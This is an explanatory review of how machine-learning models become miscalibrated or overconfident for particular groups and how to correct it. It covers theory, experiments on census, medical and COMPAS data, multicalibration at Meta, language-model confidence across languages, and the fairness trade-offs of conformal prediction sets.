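If a model fails a calibration check for a group by more than chance can explain, its probabilities do not match that group's recorded outcomes. Assuming the records are sound, this is a fault in the model and a good reason to ask whether the group is being treated unfairly. It doesn't settle whether the treatment is unfair, partly because a fault need not harm the people it concerns. The San Francisco model underestimated the risk of some patients under 60, but only those with scores above 40%. If the hospital offered extra care to everyone with a score above 40%, all of these patients would still receive it. If it offered care only above 60%, some could miss out because of the error.

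The Adult Income result doesn't show whether the network's scores are too high or too low. Overconfidence about people aged 35 to 65 could mean that the network gives some of them too high a chance of a good income and others too low a chance. A lender who relied on the network might be too generous to some 50-year-olds and too strict with others. To find out who is harmed, an auditor would have to examine both the scores and how lenders use them.

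The group may also have no plausible complaint of unfair treatment as a group. In one experiment on Orange County data, Guy and colleagues found that a recalibrated model's overall miscalibration was no larger than chance would produce. The worst-calibrated group in their search was defined by language, the sexes of the householders, whether the census had filled in a missing answer about a telephone, and two technical variables from the survey's design. The model's error for this group may be real and worth correcting, but hardly anyone would describe the group's members as victims of discrimination.

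Vashistha and Farahi consider passing their test necessary but not sufficient for fair decisions. They treat a model as locally calibrated until an evaluator finds enough evidence that it isn't. This protects developers from false alarms, but it makes errors harder to establish for small groups. Suppose a model is 80% confident about everyone in a group of 100 but right only 72% of the time. A test of average confidence at the usual 5% level would miss this 8-point error about half the time. In a group of 10,000, the same test would detect an error of only 0.8 points equally often. The test can therefore miss a much larger error in a minority than one it detects in the majority.

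## Experiments on why models become overconfident for one group

A calibration check can show that a model is miscalibrated for one group, but it does not reveal the cause. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) narrowed down the possible causes for models trained only to predict accurately, with no fairness requirement. They proved that if such a model's predictions are close to the best possible, it must also be close to calibrated within groups. If a group's scores are badly miscalibrated, the model's predictions are therefore well short of the best possible. The model may fit the data poorly or lack information about the group, or the population may have changed since training.

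### A bound on the calibration gap

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its scores are from the outcomes. With squared error, the loss is the average of (Y − S)². On average, no score can beat the true frequency of the outcome among people with the same features X and the same group G,

S* = P(Y = 1 | X, G).

The excess loss is the model's loss minus the loss of S*. The calibration gap is the average distance, over the whole population, between a person's score and the share of people in their group with that score who have the outcome. Liu and colleagues prove that

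calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss / κ),

where κ is 1 for squared error and about 2.9 for logistic loss, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes. The same bound applies to departures from same-score parity. For those alone, an earlier version of the work, *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning* (2018), has a 2 in place of the 4.

For squared error, the argument is short.

1. The excess loss equals the average squared distance between S and S*.
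2. Among people in one group with the same score, the average of S* is the share who have the outcome. The calibration error for these people is therefore no larger than the average distance between S and S*.
3. An average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance.

So with squared error, the calibration gap is at most √(excess loss), which is a tighter limit than the general formula gives. Suppose we know only each person's original score and whether they belong to group A or B. The best scores are then 0.8 and 0.2 in A and 0.6 and 0.4 in B. The model's scores are correct for A and 20 points off for B, so its excess loss is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The limit is √0.02, or about 14 points, and the actual gap over both groups is 10 points.

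The bound is much looser for small groups. For a group that makes up a share γ of the population, it rises to √(excess loss / γ). If B were 5% of the population, the model's scores for B would still be 20 points off, but its loss would be only about 1% above the best possible loss.

Liu and colleagues split the excess loss into three parts, caused by too few training examples, a type of model that is too simple, and features that do not fully identify group membership when it matters for the outcome. In the example, the original scores have a loss of 0.22. Without group membership, the best scores would be 0.7 and 0.3, for a loss of 0.21. Adding group membership as a feature would lower the best loss to 0.20. Half of the 0.02 excess therefore comes from poor fit and half from missing information about the group.

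In the worst case, the calibration gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, whichever learning method the developer uses. For a group that makes up a fraction γ of the data, the relevant number is about γn, so halving that group's gap can take four times as many examples from the group.

The theorem assumes that the people a model scores come from the same population as its training examples. If the population changes, a model can become miscalibrated even if its calibration was nearly perfect when training ended.

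### Experiments with more data and fewer features

Liu and colleagues tested the theory with logistic regression. They trained it on 80% of the Adult Income records, with 14 features per person, and compared groups within each tenth of the scores. The 95% confidence intervals for women's and men's outcome rates overlapped in every tenth, as did those for Black and white people, even when the model did not receive sex or race. The results were similar for groups defined by age, education, working hours or combinations of features. The scores were also close to calibrated on data from Broward County.

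Overlapping intervals are a lenient test, because the intervals for small groups are wide and can hide real errors, so the trends are better evidence. As the number of training examples rose to about 10,000, the loss and the departure from same-score parity both fell, and the departure almost disappeared for race. Differences between groups in the average score of people with the same outcome did not shrink. When the researchers removed features or restricted the model in other ways, both the loss and the departure from same-score parity rose.

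Kelly and Smyth's overconfident neural network, trained on the same census dataset, is consistent with the theorem. Its excess loss was large because a wrong answer given with near certainty adds almost the maximum possible squared error.

### Missing information about the group

Parikh and colleagues trained models without telling them each person's group, then tested how well other models could predict the group from the first models' internal features. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group ranks above a randomly chosen member of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They also removed half of the people with the outcome from the group with the lower base rate, in both the training and test data, to make the base rates differ more. The last column of the table shows the part of the difference in base rates that was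 not reflected in the average scores.

| Data | Groups | AUROC for group | Difference in base rates | Part missed by average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, fluid in the lungs | Women, men | 0.98 | 10 points | 1 point |
| Adult Income | Women, men | 0.93 | 25 points | 2 points |
| American communities, violent crime | Smaller or larger Black population | 0.79 | 54 points | 23 points |
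| Dutch census, high-level occupation | Women, men | 0.77 | 42 points | 22 points |
| COMPAS data, reoffending | White, Black defendants | 0.68 | 30 points | 13 points |

When the models could identify the group almost perfectly, the gap between the groups' average scores was about 10% smaller than the gap between their base rates. In the other cases it was 40% to 50% smaller, so the models overpredicted for the group with the lower base rate relative to the other group. We would expect this from the theorem. But the datasets also differ in size and in how well the features predict the outcome, so missing information about the group may not explain the whole pattern.

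### Forcing the groups to look alike

Some developers remove information about sex or race from a model's internal features, hoping to make the model fairer. Parikh and colleagues tested this by training models whose features had nearly the same distribution in both groups. They then fitted the recalibration regression from the first section to each group. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough.

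| | Women, ordinary training | Women, after removal | Men, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.96 | 0.06 | 1.34 |
| Dutch census | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.65 |

If the regression's intercept is zero and its slope is 1, the outcome rates of people with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 differ by 60 percentage points. With a slope of 0.51, the difference is 34 points. With the slope of 0.06 for women on Adult Income, it is only 4 points, so the women's scores were almost useless for predicting their incomes. With the slope of 1.65 for the men, it is 82 points, so the men's outcome rates differed more than their scores did.

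Women had the lower base rate in both datasets. Once their features had the same distribution as the men's, about as many women as men received high scores, but far fewer women had the outcome. This probably explains much of the fall in the slope. Matching the features also shifted the average scores, which on the Dutch data were 22 points too high for women and 22 points too low for men. Together, these errors are about as large as the difference in base rates. Matching the distribution of the scores instead of the internal features produced the same total error.

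However, whether the Adult Income model was overconfident about women depends on the measure. After half the high-earning women were removed, only about 6% of the remaining women earned more than $50,000, but their average score was about 18%. Few scores were above 0.5, so the model mostly predicted that women did not earn more than $50,000. Its confidence in those predictions was roughly 82%, and about 94% of them were correct. For men, its confidence was about 80% and its accuracy about 69%. Comparing confidence with accuracy therefore suggests that the model was underconfident about women and overconfident about men, while the slope gives the opposite result. An auditor would need both the slope and the average scores to describe this model correctly.

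The effect on the slope was much weaker for the chest X-rays, where base rates differed less. For fluid in the lungs, the women's slope fell only from 0.98 to 0.88, although their average score became 7 points too high.

Parikh and colleagues also tried a milder method that matches the groups' features separately among people with the outcome and people without it. The slopes returned to about what they were with ordinary training. On Adult Income, though, the difference between the groups' average scores was still 15 points smaller than the difference between their base rates, compared with 2 points smaller with ordinary training. The scores were too high for women relative to men, as the impossibility proof predicts for balanced but imperfect scores.

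### Changed base rates

A model can also become miscalibrated for one group without changing. Suppose that group A's base rate falls from 50% to 20%, perhaps because a new treatment prevents many cases, but the distribution of scores stays the same among people with the outcome and among people without it. Of 1,000 people, 200 now have the outcome, and 160 of them score 0.8. Of the 800 who do not have it, 160 also score 0.8. The outcome rate has therefore dropped to 50% among people who score 0.8 and to about 6% among those who score 0.2.

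*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* gives the general formula. If the base rate was π in training and is now π′, a score S that was calibrated should become

(π′/π) S / [(π′/π) S + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π)) (1 − S)].

This divides the odds of every score in the example by four, which changes the intercept of the recalibration regression but leaves the slope at 1. A changed base rate alone therefore causes overprediction or underprediction. If a group's slope is well below 1, an auditor should look for another cause.

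Parikh and colleagues confirmed the effect on average scores. They trained models on data where both groups had the same base rate, then tested them on data where the rates increasingly differed. The difference between the groups' average errors grew for every method, including ordinary training. As an example of how base rates can change, they describe new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better and so raise its recorded rate of a disease. Scores that were calibrated for both groups would then be too low for only that group.

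*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* studied a version of this problem with non-demographic groups. Its models predicted whether a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung, and the groups were images with and without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the training data, a drain appeared in 75% of the images with a collapsed lung and 25% of the images without one. Ordinary training fitted the models' scores to each group's base rate in that data. On test images where a collapsed lung was equally common with and without a drain, scores were too high for images with a drain and too low for the rest.

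The error reversed the model's ranking of difficult cases. When patients with a collapsed lung had no drain and patients without a collapsed lung had one, the AUROC for the diagnosis was 0.23, far worse than guessing. The model had learned to recognize the drain used as treatment, so it is least useful for patients whom doctors have not yet diagnosed. The test set had only 100 images, but the result varied little over ten training runs.

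### A survey with small groups

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, discussed in the first section, seems to show a large difference between groups without any deliberate change to the data. Its models predicted how 4,591 American adults would answer a question about the effects of artificial intelligence, with five possible answers from "very positive" to "very negative". One of the models, XGBoost, based its predictions on 66 other survey answers. The researchers repeated the training and testing on 100 random splits of the respondents and compared 12 groups defined by ethnicity and education.

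Overconfidence ranged from 1.7 to 11.6 points across groups, and almost all of this variation came from differences in accuracy, not in confidence. A shortage of examples does not seem to explain the largest gap, which was for Hispanic respondents with a college degree. That group had 209 members, while the group with the smallest gap, Asian and other respondents with some college education, had only 144.

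Chance could plausibly explain the differences between groups. With 209 people, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and repeating the analysis on new splits of the same people does not reduce it much. If the model were overconfident by about 5 points for everyone, the 12 results would still vary roughly as much as they did. Although the study is good evidence that XGBoost was overconfident overall, it is weak evidence that the overconfidence differed between groups.

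### Language models in different languages

The recent measurements of language models mostly compare languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, language models adapted to choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. Companies use them to sort requests or block harmful ones, and often accept any answer above a confidence threshold. The models answered the same questions in English and 13 other languages. The table gives the change from English in percentage points, averaged over the models. The last column is the accuracy of accepted answers at a threshold that gives 95% accuracy in English.

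| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Added overconfidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 2.3 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 3.5 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 2.7 | 90.0% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 1.6 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy, so overconfidence grew by about half of the lost accuracy. In English the models were overconfident by 0.4 points on average. The added overconfidence is small in most languages, but a company that used the English threshold for Tamil would accept twice as many wrong answers as it intended, 10% instead of 5%.

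The base model, the general language model that a developer adapts, made a large difference in Tamil. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15 points of accuracy on average and became 5.3 points more overconfident, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4 points and became 1.5 points more overconfident. One developer had models built on each, which lost 15 and 3 points of accuracy respectively. The base model mattered far less in German, Spanish and Malay, where no group of models with the same base lost more than 2.2 points on average.

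The results also depended on how the test questions were translated. On questions translated by people, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and overconfidence rose by 1.9. On questions that Du and colleagues translated with a language model, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points and overconfidence did not rise. A comparison on identical questions confirmed that the machine translations were easier, so a developer who tests a model only on machine-translated questions could miss much of the problem.

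In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tried to separate poor calibration from question difficulty, using 500 multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The main results cover seven openly available models, which are smaller and older than the best current ones. In the African languages, these models were right about half as often as in English, and their calibration error was 19 points higher.

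When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, to match English accuracy to that in the African languages, the gap reversed, and calibration error was 9 points lower in the African languages than in English. This happened because the models had answered many of the hardest English questions confidently and wrongly. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect how models behave on hard questions in any language. But this comparison sets ordinary questions in one language against unusually difficult ones in another, and it may hide a real weakness in the models' confidence.

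Grimbly also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, and most of this gap remained when the comparison was limited to questions that were equally difficult in English. But accuracy was lower in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so the study could not establish whether the models' confidence was a weaker signal of correctness or the questions were harder for them. Either way, people who rely on the answers are at risk. A model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions if it had to keep its error rate no higher than in English.

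How a model expresses confidence also affects its calibration. When Grimbly asked the models to state their confidence in words or percentages, the calibration error in the African languages rose from 43 to 56 points, while in English it stayed about the same. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that among the answers OpenAI's GPT-4o worded with strong certainty, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. This measure reflects accuracy as well as calibration, since more mistakes would raise it even if the model chose its wording equally well in both languages.

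There is much less evidence on demographic groups. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asked models to take on personas of different genders, races and ages and to estimate how many of a set of questions they would get right. In every demographic category, Gemma 2 and Mixtral overestimated their results by a wider margin than two Llama models did. Because the models were playing personas, these results do not show whether a model is overconfident when it answers questions from real members of those groups.

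### Whether the cause matters morally

Lazar and Stone argue that a model is unjust if someone could have improved it for a disadvantaged group without a disproportionate burden, so the cause of a gap matters a great deal on their view. The developer with two models could have offered Tamil speakers the better one. The gap that Parikh and colleagues produced by removing information about sex is also avoidable, since ordinary training on the same data leaves a much smaller one. A developer who removes this information to make a model fairer may deserve less blame than a careless one, but the good intention doesn't help the women and men who receive wrong scores.

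The case is harder when the model lacks information about the group. In the example of A and B, a developer could eliminate half of the excess loss by giving everyone scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Eliminating the other half requires information about group membership, which the law may forbid a lender or employer to use. If so, B's scores would remain 10 points too extreme and A's 10 points too cautious. People in B could still object, but their complaint would be as much about the law as about the developer.

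Lack of data is a better excuse for inaccuracy than for overconfidence. Learning what predicts the outcome in B may take thousands of records, and no amount will help if the outcome is largely unpredictable. Detecting overconfidence takes far fewer. If a model is 80% confident about people in B and right about 60% of them, a sample of about 50 people whose outcomes are known has a 90% chance of revealing the problem. A gap of 5 points would take about 700 people. A developer who cannot find 700 members of a small group has a reasonable excuse for missing a 5-point gap, but hardly anyone who uses a model on a group at scale has that excuse for missing a 20-point gap, because they need only about 50 people to detect it.

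When the population changes after training, much of the responsibility passes to whoever uses the model. The developer may have been unable to foresee that a disease would become rarer in one group, but a hospital that records its patients' outcomes can notice that the model's scores no longer match those outcomes.

Liu and colleagues are more sceptical of calibration itself. They argue that, since ordinary training tends to produce it, calibration is a suitable standard of fairness only where we would expect ordinary training to be fair, given enough data. A lender may pass the test simply because it trained its model well on records that reflect past discrimination, so a pass should not be treated as proof of fairness. This does not weaken the complaint of a group for which the model fails, because ordinary training usually meets the standard and developers can reasonably be expected to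 meet it for everyone.

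## Experiments on correcting miscalibration by group

Group B's scores are easy to correct in principle, since recalibration replaces 0.8 with 0.6 and 0.2 with 0.4. As in the court example, the effect on people in B depends on the cut-off. Suppose the score is the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. If a lender approves everyone above 0.5, the correction changes neither its decisions nor its error rates. If the cut-off is 0.7, the lender approves 500 people in B before the correction and none after it, while it still approves 500 people in A.

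The second lender's cut-off of 0.7 makes commercial sense if it earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default. With the original scores, it earned $50,000 on the 500 loans in A and lost $50,000 on the 500 loans in B. But accurate scores also deny credit to the 300 people in B who would have repaid, because the model can't distinguish them from the 200 who would default.

### Separate recalibration for each group

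The most direct method is to collect fresh records with known outcomes, split them by group and fit a separate correction to each. The correction might be Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a step-shaped curve that never falls as the score rises. For B, which has only two scores, both methods replace each score with the share of people with that score who had the outcome.

Recalibrating each group separately is less reliable when a group is small. If the developer has n people in B at each score, chance gives the corrected scores a typical error of √(0.24/n), which is 11 percentage points for 20 people and 5 points for 100. Recalibrating A and B together would give everyone 0.7 or 0.3, which is 10 points off for B. Separate recalibration is therefore more accurate for B only when there are more than about 24 people in B at each score.

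Recalibration can also create new overconfidence. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, covers whole populations, not groups. In one collection of datasets with more than two possible answers, isotonic regression lowered the ECE by 1.3 points on average, and Platt scaling lowered it by 1.1. But isotonic regression also raised the logistic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, by 0.14. This is probably because isotonic regression fits a step-shaped curve, which can assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 when everyone in a narrow range of scores happens to have the same outcome. That is more likely in a small group.

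The main objection to separate recalibration is that it uses group membership. Suppose two applicants have the same income, credit history and original score of 0.8. After recalibration, the applicant in A would still have 0.8 but the one in B would have 0.6, so at a cut-off of 0.7 only the applicant in A would get a loan. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the view behind this objection as procedural fairness, which requires the same process for everyone. One version, "fairness through unawareness", removes group membership and any proxies for it from the data. The paper contrasts procedural fairness with substantive fairness, which allows different treatment to make outcomes more equal.

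People's reactions to the objection may depend on who loses. If the outcome were a new arrest and the court detained everyone above 0.7, the same correction would free 500 people in B, and the complaint would come from people in A who stayed in jail despite having the same record and original score as someone freed. The objection also applies to some corrections more than others. Recalibrating everyone together doesn't use group membership, and in several experiments it did nearly as well as methods that use it.

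### When multicalibration helped

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times to test how much they improve on ordinary training and recalibration. They used five tabular datasets, covering income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical care, plus two text datasets and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset, such as Black women or married people over 60. Their main measure was the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group, using a smoothed version of the ECE.

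The table gives this error for six kinds of model on the medical data, which have about 10,000 records. The multicalibration column shows results for the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

| Model | No correction | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
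| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |

Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats a person's features as unrelated to one another, improved the most. Isotonic regression achieved most of that gain without using group information. The neural network, random forest and logistic regression started with fairly low errors, and neither this algorithm nor a newer one improved them by more than chance could explain. This fits Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt's theorem about models trained well for accuracy.

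After multicalibration, all six models have the same figure of 0.104 and the same accuracy, 83.5%. This is odd, because the method is supposed to correct the model it is given. Hansen and colleagues tried holding back between 5% and 100% of the training data for the correction. If the search settled on 100%, no data was left to train a model, and the algorithm built its scores more or less from group membership alone. The fall from 0.287 to 0.104 would then have come from replacing naive Bayes with a new model rather than from correcting it. Chance probably also accounts for some of the remaining error, because groups could be as small as 0.5% of a dataset, or about 50 people here.

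The results on three of the other tabular datasets were similar, with gains of at most 0.01 for models that were already well calibrated. On the mortgage data, however, the worst-group error fell by 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, perhaps because the task was harder and ordinary training left more error to remove.

Multicalibration also helped larger text and image models in five of six cases. It lowered the worst-group error from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that looked for cancer in images of tissue, and from 0.060 to 0.043 for DistilBERT, a small language model that classified comments as toxic or not. Isotonic regression did better on DistilBERT, lowering the error to 0.032, and it improved on the original model in four of the six cases.

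Multicalibration has drawbacks that ordinary recalibration mostly avoids. It needs data that the developer could otherwise use for training. On the mortgage data, the neural network had its lowest worst-group error when 40% of the training data went to the correction, but its accuracy was then about 2 points below its best, which it reached with 10%. Using the same data for training and correction often failed, and on the credit data it typically raised the worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.1. The best settings also varied between models and datasets, and one full search took hours. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a standard method such as isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst group's error is then acceptable.

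### Multicalibration in use at Meta

The largest deployment is at Meta, which uses the algorithm described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) in hundreds of models that together make more than a million predictions a second. Developers list features, such as age and country, and do not have to define groups.

The algorithm works in rounds. Each round fits a series of decision trees that predict the outcome from the features and the current score. Because the score is an input, a tree can pick out, say, older users in one country with scores above 0.7 and lower their scores if they are too high. The next round starts from the corrected scores. The algorithm stops when another round would make predictions worse on held-out data. If even the first round makes them worse, it keeps the original model.

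Among people with scores near 0, a small branch of a tree may by chance contain nobody with the outcome, and the algorithm would then push their scores even closer to 0. To prevent this overconfidence, the algorithm requires the sum of S × (1 − S) over the people in each branch to exceed a minimum, where S is a person's score. A hundred people with scores of 0.5 contribute 25 to that sum, compared with about 1 for a hundred people with scores of 0.01.

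In live tests on 27 models, Tax and colleagues found that the method did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. Among more than 120 models on another of Meta's systems, it improved the logistic loss for 89% and the ECE for 86%. This is good evidence that multicalibration can work at scale without harming accuracy. But the figures are for all users together, so they don't show how much any group's overconfidence fell or whether gaps between groups narrowed.

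*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) later supported using a stopping rule. The paper proves that multicalibration error on the training data falls at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the guaranteed upper bound on the error. But its experiments showed that the developer has to stop early to keep the error low on new data.

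### Fairness methods on the COMPAS data

Unlike recalibration, many fairness methods aim for equal error rates. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Hadi Elzayn and Jacob Goldin tested how such methods affect calibration. They trained models on the COMPAS data, without using race, to predict a new arrest within two years. They recalibrated the models for the whole population, then measured the two gaps between Black and white defendants that the identity adds together, net miscalibration and net error imbalance.

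Researchers tested nine methods from two widely used software packages. One reweights the training data, five add a fairness condition during training, and three change the predictions afterwards. Methods that reduced one gap tended to widen the other and raise the total. The same happened on datasets about income, bank marketing and credit. In a separate test, a logistic regression was penalized for differences in average scores between people with the same outcome. Heavier penalties reduced those differences but made the model more miscalibrated by race.

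The identity implies that the total rises when accuracy falls. The experiment shows that common methods lose accuracy in practice, and that the loss is uneven. When the penalty applied only to people who reoffended, the gap among people who did not reoffend also shrank on some datasets. On the COMPAS data, that gap reversed direction. Giving the models more features, by contrast, generally reduced the total.

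Both gaps are net figures, so the experiment is more informative about scores that are too high or too low for a group than about scores that are too extreme.

### Prediction sets with equal coverage or equal size

A model can also express uncertainty by listing every plausible answer. A doctor might see "pneumonia or bronchitis" instead of a single diagnosis with a probability. The usual method, conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of 90%.

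1. Take cases with known answers that the model has not trained on. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of these numbers do not exceed.
3. For a new case, list every answer for which 1 minus the probability is at or below the threshold.

The list will then contain the right answer about 90% of the time, provided the new cases resemble the old ones. This share is called coverage. It can differ between groups, so some researchers require equal coverage, which they usually achieve by finding a separate threshold for each group. Others, including Cresswell and colleagues, prefer equal set size, meaning that the lists have the same average length for every group.

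Groups A and B show why the two conflict. With the original scores, the model's preferred answer is right for 80% of A and 60% of B. Suppose the target is 80% coverage. With one threshold for everyone, a random third of each group gets both answers, "yes" and "no", and the rest get only the preferred one. With separate thresholds, everyone in A gets only the preferred answer, and half of B gets both.

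| | Average length, A | Average length, B | Coverage, A | Coverage, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.33 | 1.33 | 87% | 73% |
| Separate thresholds | 1 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |

Recalibrating B's probabilities first does not guarantee that a single threshold will cover both groups equally. With scores of 0.6 and 0.4 in B, a single threshold happens to give the second row of the table. But if the target were 90%, it would cover 80% of A and 100% of B.

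Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, prove general versions of this conflict. With one threshold, the excess over the target coverage in some groups equals the shortfall in others, when groups are weighted by size. If separate thresholds give two groups lists of different average length, any common length between the two will leave the groups with unequal coverage. The size of the gap depends on how much coverage an extra answer adds, which is 20 points in A and 40 in B. Moving both groups to an average length of 1.33 adds a third of an answer in A and removes a sixth of an answer in B, so coverage rises by about 7 points in A and falls by about 7 in B.

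The theorems resemble the one on calibration and balance, but here A and B have equal base rates, and the conflict arises because the model's answers are more reliable in A.

Gao and colleagues also measured the conflict on real data with a target of 90%. The figures are root-mean-square averages over the groups.

| Data | Groups | Coverage error with one threshold | Change in length when coverage is equal | Change in coverage when length is equal |
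|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, by occupation | Women, men | 0.15 points | 0.005 answers | 0.17 points |
| Pairs of sentences, by logical relation | Ten genres of text | 1.5 points | 0.05 answers | 2.1 points |
| Photographs, by occupation | Four age groups | 0.8 points | 0.17 answers | 2.0 points |

The conflict is too small to matter for the biographies. It is more serious when a model performs much better on some groups than others, as with the photographs.

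The conflict is also less severe if coverage may exceed the target. Half of A could get both answers. Lists in both groups would then average 1.5 answers, and coverage would be 90% in A and 80% in B. Nobody in B would gain, and people in A would get less informative lists. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) describes a method that tries to reduce disparities between groups while maintaining the coverage required in each.

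Separate thresholds don't guarantee more equal coverage when groups are small. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* tested them on 12 groups of American adults, some with only 32 people available for finding a threshold. The average gap between the best- and worst-covered groups grew from 13.5 to 14.7 points. Much of both gaps is due to chance, since each group's coverage, averaged over all 100 splits of the data, ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3% before the change. A compromise worked slightly better, with a gap of 13.3 points. It gave each group a weighted average of its own threshold and the common one, with a weight of n/(n + 50) on its own, where n is the number of people available. The same idea could help a developer who recalibrates scores for a small group.

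### Whether the sets help people equally

Equal coverage is a property of the lists, but most people care about the decisions made with them. Cresswell and colleagues studied those decisions in an experiment with 600 paid participants, 200 for each of three tasks. The tasks were to guess a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, to guess it from a short biography, and to identify the emotion in a recorded voice. A quarter of the participants worked without help. The others saw lists from a model, which used one threshold, a separate threshold for each group, or a method that fixes the average length of the lists. The groups were made up of the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants.

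For each group, the researchers calculated the factor by which the lists multiplied the odds of a right answer, after adjusting for item difficulty. They then divided the largest factor by the smallest. For example, if lists multiply the odds by 1.34 for young people's photographs and by 1.06 for another group's, the ratio is 1.26. A ratio of 1 means all groups benefit equally.

| Task | Thresholds | Gap in coverage | Gap in average length | Ratio of benefits |
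|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | One | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Separate | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | One | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Separate | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices | One | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices | Separate | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal but the benefits less equal, probably because short lists are more useful than long ones. To reach the same coverage, a group that is harder for the model to predict needs longer lists, while an easier group can have shorter ones. In the photograph task, participants who saw lists with equal coverage seemed to do slightly worse on older people than participants without help, though the difference could be due to chance.

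The evidence that lists of equal length give equal benefits is weaker. For the biographies, the method that fixes average length produced lists of almost identical length for women and men (a difference of 0.01), but the ratio of benefits was 1.34, as high as with separate thresholds. For the photographs, the same method produced a larger difference in length than a single threshold did (1.10 against 0.75) but a lower ratio of benefits (1.11 against 1.26). Length clearly matters, but something else must matter too, such as which wrong answers are on the list.

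A follow-up, *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), replaced the participants with language models, which made it practical to compare five ways of building the sets. It first repeated the three tasks. Separate thresholds again gave less equal benefits in every task, but the sizes of the effects were quite different. The ratio rose only from 1.07 to 1.08 for the biographies, but from 1.11 to 1.79 for the voices. Language models can therefore roughly indicate which method is fairer, but not reliably by how much.

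With a fourth task added, predicting incomes, more equal coverage was associated with less equal benefits on every dataset, and more equal length was associated with more equal benefits. Each trend rests on only five methods. The method that best balanced fairness and usefulness set separate thresholds for types of answer, so that hard-to-recognize occupations share one threshold whoever the person is. It does not use group membership, which Liu and colleagues consider an advantage, and it avoids the objection to separate recalibration.

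### Effects on real decisions

The participants in these experiments guessed occupations and emotions, and their guesses had no effect on the people they were judging. They also saw the right answer after each guess, so they could learn when to trust the lists. A judge may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, and never finds out for a defendant who stays in jail. The comparisons of multicalibration and the COMPAS experiments involved no decision-maker. Meta's tests took place in live products but measured the quality of predictions.

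To learn how correcting scores affects decisions, researchers could randomly assign courts or clinics to receive either the original or the corrected scores, then compare their decisions for each group. The results might differ from what we would predict by assuming that everyone uses a fixed cut-off. Suppose some judges have noticed that high scores for group B are exaggerated, and they subtract 0.2 from them. If nobody tells these judges about the correction, they will treat a corrected score of 0.6 as 0.4, underestimate the risk, and be less accurate than they were with the original scores.

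A trial would also need to run long enough to show how the correction affects later data. After the lender with a cut-off of 0.7 corrects B's scores, it makes no loans to B and gets no new repayment records for the group. If the repayment rate among people with a score of 0.6 later rises to 75%, the lender won't find out, and its scores for B will be wrong again, this time too low. It could avoid this by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off, though this would lead to some extra defaults.
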